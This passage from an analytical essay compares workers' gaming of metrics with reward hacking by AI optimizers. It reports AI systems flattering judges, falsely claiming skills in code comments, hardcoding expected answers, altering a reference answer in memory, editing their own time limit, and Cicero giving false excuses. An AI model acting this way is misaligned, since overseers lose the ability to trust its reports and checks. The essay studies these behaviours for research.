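The model's helpfulness score also rose from 44.8 to 79.2, and it solved somewhat more programming problems on tests it had not seen. Someone who checked only whether the model had improved would therefore have seen no problem. People have long used flattery and padding to impress human judges, and these tricks can also work on a network trained to imitate those judges.

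A language model has also misled a judge with false claims about its own work. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system in which one model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. In one experiment that started from only three puzzles, the first model began its code with comments listing impressive skills that the simple code didn't involve. The second model based its labels on the comments, and the archive filled up. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labeller. Job applicants who exaggerate their skills also rely on a judge who accepts their claims without checking them.

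The model that turned every story into a wedding party is a stranger case. Nobody had asked for weddings, and the reward model, which scored positive sentiment, had no rule about them. Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI trained the model, later suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment may assign a much higher probability of being happy to a wedding than to other pleasant events. A wedding would then get the highest score however the story begins. This explanation makes sense, but somebody who listed the reward model's likely weaknesses beforehand would have had little reason to put weddings near the top.

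Rainbow Teaming was designed to find a language model's weak points by building a varied collection of prompts that make it give unsafe answers. The system repeatedly altered its prompts and kept those whose answers a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, some prompts became so unlike ordinary text that they confused the classifier as well as the model. The classifier began to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers with each other instead of scoring them one at a time, and found it harder to fool.

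Language models wrote the text in this search, but as with the evolved radio, small changes added up to something no person would have thought of. The researchers could explain in general that unusual text confuses a classifier, but that doesn't explain why one odd prompt fools it when a similar one fails. A neural network has no line of code where somebody could look for the answer.

### How strange the exploits are

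The table sorts the main cases by the four senses of "strange". Several entries are judgements, because the sources rarely report what the designers expected or what others had already tried.

| Exploit | Unforeseen? | Unfound by people? | Unexplained? | Beyond human execution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers left near the task | No | No | No | No |
| Making up the results of skipped steps | No | No | No | No |
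| Fooling the testing software | No | No | No | No |
| Deleting another team's file | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Sharing ideas on an unapproved board | Probably | No | No | Only the scale |
| Flattering or padding answers | No | No | No | No |
| Claiming false skills for a puzzle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turning every story into a wedding | Yes | Probably | Partly | No |
| Confusing a classifier with odd text | Yes | Probably | Partly | No, once somebody has the text |

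It is less surprising that people had missed the exploits in the last two cases than that they had missed the one in Q*bert. Thousands of people had played Q*bert for decades, but hardly anyone had tried to get a high score from these judges before the algorithms did.

A programmer or an office worker would immediately understand most of the exploits in the table. When the scorer is a written rule or an ordinary program, language-model agents tend to cheat as a knowledgeable worker would. The strange exploits appear where a search had many chances to raise its score from a learned judge. A human prior did not prevent them, although the wedding stories were still readable.

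The methods used to count exploits also favour those that people can recognize. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. A language model that read the results was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, but an exploit that nobody understands would not be among them.

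*Reward Hacking Benchmark* has a similar limit, since its fixed rules look for six known kinds of exploit and may miss new ones. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed found no exploits. Statistically, finding none in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, nearly as high as the 6.5 percent that the rules caught before the benchmark's security was tightened. The check also depended on people recognizing the exploits.

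Even a check designed to catch cheating can have gaps. Hu and colleagues built a stricter evaluator that blocked all three of the tricks they were studying, and used it to audit the models during RL. The two Qwen models still passed it on some problems, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into their programs. This is an old trick, but it was not one of the three.

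## Does workplace evidence understate what stronger optimizers will find?

A list of workers' tactics, like an evaluator built to block three known tricks, can have gaps, and it may leave out whole kinds of exploit. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The exploits that turn up depend on who or what is searching.
2. Stronger optimizers reach behaviours that workers do not.
3. Real systems contain such exploits, not just simulators.
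4. The strange exploits pay better than the obvious ones, so an optimizer that finds them will use them.

If all four are true, the record of workers' tactics understates how strange the exploits of stronger optimizers will be.

### Exploits that almost any search finds

If the exploits that turned up depended only on the system, one searcher's list would cover what every other searcher would find. Some exploits seem to be like this. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sumeet Batra's team looked for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move forward. The team removed the usual rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls, and sorted the results by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The robot reached a value of zero, which had seemed impossible for walking, by falling over at once and pushing itself along on its hips with its torso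 and hands in the air.

Years earlier, a six-legged robot trained with a different kind of algorithm had learned to flip upside down and travel without using its feet. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast, and they grew into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which counted as fast movement. RL later produced closely related tricks. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking does not depend on a particular algorithm.

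The same evidence partly undermines the first premise, since it shows different searchers finding much the same thing. People and algorithms can also find the same strategies, as they did with six in NHL 26. But the searchers in the robot examples had a lot in common. They all controlled simulated bodies, and none had built-in information about what walking should look like.

The more searchers differ, the more their results differ. Earlier algorithms trained in the NetHack environment without finding the hallucination trick, which turned up only when a language model's preferences guided the search. A list of workers' tactics is therefore probably a good guide only to the exploits that are easy to reach from almost any starting point.

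### Moves that people had ruled out

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days. David Silver, one of its creators, recalled that it gradually discovered all the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over many centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. Anyone comparing the program with human players halfway through its training might have concluded that it was only finding what people already knew.

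In poker, a professional might bet up to $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if feeling bold. In 2017, a program called Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot that size. Noam Brown, who led the project, said strong players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players. The bets were very effective when used in the right places, and they have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

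People may also know that a strategy works and still not use it. Diplodocus, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, often built fleets when it played Germany, which left Germany's border with France weakly defended. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, found this extremely effective. He thinks he could improve his average results by copying it, but he won't play the full opening because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

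Dharna and colleagues point out that RL favours a high average reward, while people often give more weight to the worst outcome. A driver with rent to pay has good reason to do the same. Workers may therefore pass up some profitable tactics they know about, as well as those they have never thought of.

These strategies are all legitimate, and people soon understood them. They support the claim that a stronger search finds strategies people don't use, but not the claim that it finds strategies people can't understand.

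CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that converts images from one style to another, comes closer to that. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, and scored it partly on how well the final photograph matched the original. A map leaves out most of a photograph's detail, so an ordinary conversion would lose it. The network instead hid the detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one case it restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. The researchers could explain the exploit, but nobody could draw such a map by hand, and an inspector who looked only at the maps would have found nothing wrong.

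### Failed assumptions in real systems

Many of the strangest exploits come from physics engines and old video games. These exploits can depend on physically impossible events, such as a ramp sliding through a wall, so they could be irrelevant to a delivery company or a warehouse.

Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection and reply that the problem underlying the bug is a "failure of abstraction". Designers work with a simplified picture of a system, and an agent can exploit whatever the picture gets wrong. The false assumption is usually unintentional, because the detail never occurred to anyone. Such mistakes become more likely as tasks become too complex for designers to consider every detail. This applies to software that pays drivers as much as to software that simulates a ramp.

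The false assumption can be about the physical world, as in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount. In 2014 Mario Krenn wrote a program that randomly combined virtual lasers, crystals and other laboratory equipment to look for arrangements that would produce complex forms of quantum entanglement. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He assumed that the limit was nine dimensions (three times three), but a week later the program had found a state with ten.

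The simulator's result was correct, contrary to what Krenn had thought. In the program's arrangement, it was impossible to tell which crystal the photons had come from, and this uncertainty provided the extra dimension. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realized that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about. This was a discovery rather than an exploit, but it would have surprised a designer who had relied on the limit of nine just as much.

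Real systems can also have a weakness that a sealed simulator lacks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any task specification has to exist somewhere, whether as a computer file or a preference in someone's head, and that an agent in the real world may be able to change it. For example, a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

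Some programs have already interfered with the software that checks or limits them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. According to Alex Novikov, one of its developers, FunSearch found the reference answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. When The AI Scientist's experiments hit their two-hour limit, the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiments faster.

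The reply to the objection is convincing but incomplete. Real systems contain features that their designers never considered, as did the laboratory where the evolved radio picked up nearby computers. But a system can contain an exploit that is impractical to find, especially if every trial has to take place on a live delivery platform. The danger is greater when an optimizer can do most of its searching on a copy of the software or from a published description.

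### The weakness in HAWK

Cryptographers publish their designs so that others can search them for weaknesses. One such design was HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check whether a message came from the holder of a secret key. The check is a proxy, because the computer can only test whether the numbers fit, not see who signed the message. An attacker who works out the key can also pass the test.

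HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers could not forge. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK was based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. It started with a highly structured lattice and disguised it. Its security depended on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

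Cryptographers knew what sort of thing might break HAWK. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could recover the key with far less work. This would halve the number of bits of security, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. But nobody had shown that an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK, and the scheme survived two years of expert review.

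Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. Several copies of the model read the published research, tried out ideas and ran calculations. The one researcher who worked with them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

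*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates the attack's effect on the two larger versions of HAWK. The table also includes Anthropic's figures for the smallest version.

| Version | Estimated cost of finding the key before | Estimated cost with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

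Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half. By these estimates, the number of bits falls by 28 to 41 percent, which still reduces the work needed to attack HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion. The two larger versions would still take far too much computation to break in practice, but Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored its security but removed most of its efficiency advantage over rival schemes.

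Nobody had found the weakness, but it was not hard to understand once somebody pointed it out. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Saarinen likewise notes in the workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that HAWK's own team knew most of the ingredients.

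People had also come close. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded, and van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Leiden University does not say whether this person already knew of Claude's attack, which would have made the search much easier.

In a message that Saarinen reproduces, the cryptographer Cong Ling, whose team had proposed its own attacks on HAWK, wrote that AI had "outpaced" them. "Outpaced" fits the evidence better than saying that people could never have found the weakness, because cryptographers might have broken HAWK within months. Q*bert players, by contrast, missed the blinking-platform exploit for decades.

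HAWK is therefore strong evidence that a carefully reviewed design can contain an exploit its reviewers missed, but weaker evidence that the exploit will be strange. Anthropic was also reporting its best results, and it mentions improving attacks on three other well-known algorithms by less than a factor of ten. HAWK was a new scheme whose designers had pushed hard for efficiency, so it was probably an easier target than most.

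Workplace software usually gets much less outside scrutiny than HAWK did. But its owners keep the code private, so an optimizer would have to learn how the software works without seeing the code, as drivers do.

### When the easy exploit wins

Even if a system contains strange exploits, an optimizer may never get to them, because it has found something simpler that pays well enough.

For example, Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing the video game Pokémon Red for seeing unfamiliar screens, hoping it would explore. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent left the first house but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different images. Staying there earned reward more easily than travelling to the next town. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

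Language models also exploit loopholes when doing so takes less effort than solving the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) bases a method of detecting reward hacking on this observation.

An easy exploit can keep an agent from finding a better one. Suppose an ordinary exploit earns 5 points and turns up once in 100 episodes of trying things at random, while a strange one earns 10 points and turns up once in a million. An agent that kept trying things at random for 100 million episodes would almost certainly find both. But a standard RL agent finds the ordinary exploit first and soon repeats it nearly all the time. If it tries anything else in only one episode in a thousand, the strange exploit turns up once in a billion episodes. The agent would switch to the strange exploit if it found it, but it has only about a 10 percent chance of finding it in 100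 million episodes.

Anthropic's other main result, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, shows how people can push a search past this point. AES encrypts data in at least ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. In the first runs, Claude concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher sent a few short messages asking for new ideas, including one when Claude was still looking for simple attacks and another when it proposed switching to a different cipher. Three days after the last message, Claude found an idea that led to an attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

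The attack still requires far more resources than anyone has, so no one can test it by running it. Claude took about a week to find it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In cases like this, a more persistent search may produce results that are harder for people to understand, or at least slower to check.

The cases so far do not show that strange exploits generally earn more reward. Q*bert's blinking platforms earned far more points than ordinary play. But the boat in CoastRunners beat human players with a trick that anyone can understand, and an agent that crafted phantom items in Minecraft missed the larger rewards that real tools would have brought. The mathematics of Goodhart's law shows that the very highest scores can come mainly from the gap between the proxy and the goal, but not that a search will reach those scores.

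The fourth premise becomes more plausible once designers start to close the easy exploits, because a strange exploit then only has to earn more reward than whatever options remain. In StarCraft II, according to Dharna and colleagues, the agents broke out of the simulator's control after the researchers patched the shield trick. A company that has blocked false locations and limited surge prices has removed some of the tricks that a stronger optimizer might have used instead of stranger ones.

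If the search reaches a rare exploit, training can quickly make it common. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict when this will happen in language models that learn to program by RL. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. After learning from a few reference runs, the method predicted the onset in other runs with a median error of 11.3 percent. It sorts a model's behaviour into categories and estimates how training will make each one more or less common. Developers can therefore get some warning of exploits that fit a category, but probably not of exploits that nobody has thought to include.

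### What gets into each record

A tactic appears in a study of workers only if somebody finds it, notices that it works, understands it well enough to describe it, and is willing to admit to it. Strange exploits are less likely than ordinary gaming to meet several of these conditions.

Suppose workers use 100 tactics, of which ten are strange. They can describe 80 percent of the ordinary tactics but only 20 percent of the strange ones, and will admit to half of those they can describe. An interviewer would hear of 36 ordinary tactics and one strange one. Strange tactics would make up less than 3 percent of those reported, compared with 10 percent of those in use.

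Forums are also biased towards tactics that require cooperation. Drivers who want to log off together have to tell each other, and #DeclineNow could work only if many people joined. A driver who finds a profitable bug gains nothing by posting it, since other drivers would compete for the same money and the company might fix the bug. Outsiders can also notice phones in trees more easily than a trick inside an app. The best-documented tactics may therefore be the hardest to keep secret rather than the most profitable.

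Collections of AI exploits have the opposite problem. *Specification gaming examples in AI* combines several earlier lists and invites readers to submit "interesting examples" that are missing. By 2020 it held about 60 examples. Of the 26 anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues, 16 had not been formally documented before, and the scientists involved supplied them first-hand. First-hand accounts make the individual stories more reliable, but they don't show how many projects produced nothing worth reporting, so we can't use these collections to estimate how often exploits occur.

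One well-documented case is enough to prove that strange exploits exist, but such collections cannot show how common they are. Dharna and colleagues argue that creativity and "even mischief" are the rule for AI agents, because different algorithms find similar exploits. That similarity shows that the behaviour is not peculiar to one method, but cases chosen for surprise cannot establish what usually happens.

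Benchmarks do give rates, but they include few strange exploits, because they mostly count what their designers already knew how to recognize.

### Why more reports from workers would not close the gap

Collecting more reports may seem the obvious remedy. Good–Turing estimation, a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, shows what more reports can and cannot do. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

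chance of something new ≈ f₁ / N

Here N is the number of observations so far, and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If four out of 200 worker reports each describe a tactic that no other report mentions, the chance that the next report describes a new tactic is about 4 in 200, or 2 percent.

This works because we can treat one of the 200 reports, chosen at random, as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report mentioned the same tactic, which is true of four of the 200.

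At 2 percent, the list looks almost complete for similar workers under the same conditions. Another 100 of their reports would add about two tactics on average, or fewer. The formula assumes that the next report comes from such a worker, so it can't be used to estimate what an RL agent would find with a copy of the software and 100 million attempts.

Suppose only one worker's report in a million describes a bug in the software that an agent finds in nearly every training run. Even with 20,000 reports, a hundred times as many as before, the researcher would have a 98 percent chance of missing it. As reports accumulated, fewer of them would describe anything new, so the researcher would grow more confident in the list, though it would probably still omit this bug.

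The estimate can also be too low for workers themselves, because they copy each other. If 150 of the 200 reports repeat tactics that people read about on the same forum, only 50 are independent. Four unique tactics among those 50 suggest at least an 8 percent chance of a new one, and more if some of the copied tactics had only one original source.

A better test is to have a different kind of searcher explore the same system and compare the results. If an agent found ten exploits and workers knew only six of them, the workers' list would have missed 40 percent of the agent's discoveries, regardless of the formula's estimate for the next worker. Fuchs and colleagues came close to such a test with NHL 26 but did not report the totals needed for this calculation.

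### Gaming that workers may do more

Workers' reports can also overstate some kinds of gaming. A mouse jiggler lets an office worker take a break, and dodging UberPool requests saves a driver from annoying detours. A program doesn't get tired or bored, so it has no use for such tactics unless they also raise its reward. Some workers game a system partly because they think its owners treat them unfairly. An employer who expected an agent to game a system for the same reasons might spend money on the wrong safeguards.

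Much of workers' gaming also depends on other people. For example, drivers agree to log off together, and freelancers bargain over ratings. An agent trained only in a simulated yard can't persuade a customer to do anything.

But this difference does not apply to every agent. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. Learning this required no knowledge of people, because their judgements were the agent's reward.

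Cicero, a program trained on human language to negotiate in Diplomacy, was supposed to send only messages that matched its plans. According to Dharna and colleagues, it sometimes stopped replying to an ally when an honest answer would have hurt its position, then often apologized later for not having seen the message in time. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with it. Cicero had presumably learned the excuse from records of human games, so in this case people's social habits were a good guide to what the program would do.

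Agents may also collude in ways that are hard to recognize from workers' examples. In PAIRED, a method for generating practice tasks, one agent sets tasks for two others and earns more when the first does better than the second. This is meant to produce tasks that are difficult but possible. When researchers tried the method on simulated robots, the task-setter made the task easy for the first agent and pushed the second with much stronger forces.

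The researchers had not given the agents a forum or chat group for communicating, and they never fully worked out how the task-setter told the two robots apart. The robots may have tended to move into different positions, and the favoured one may have learned to return to positions that the task-setter could recognize.
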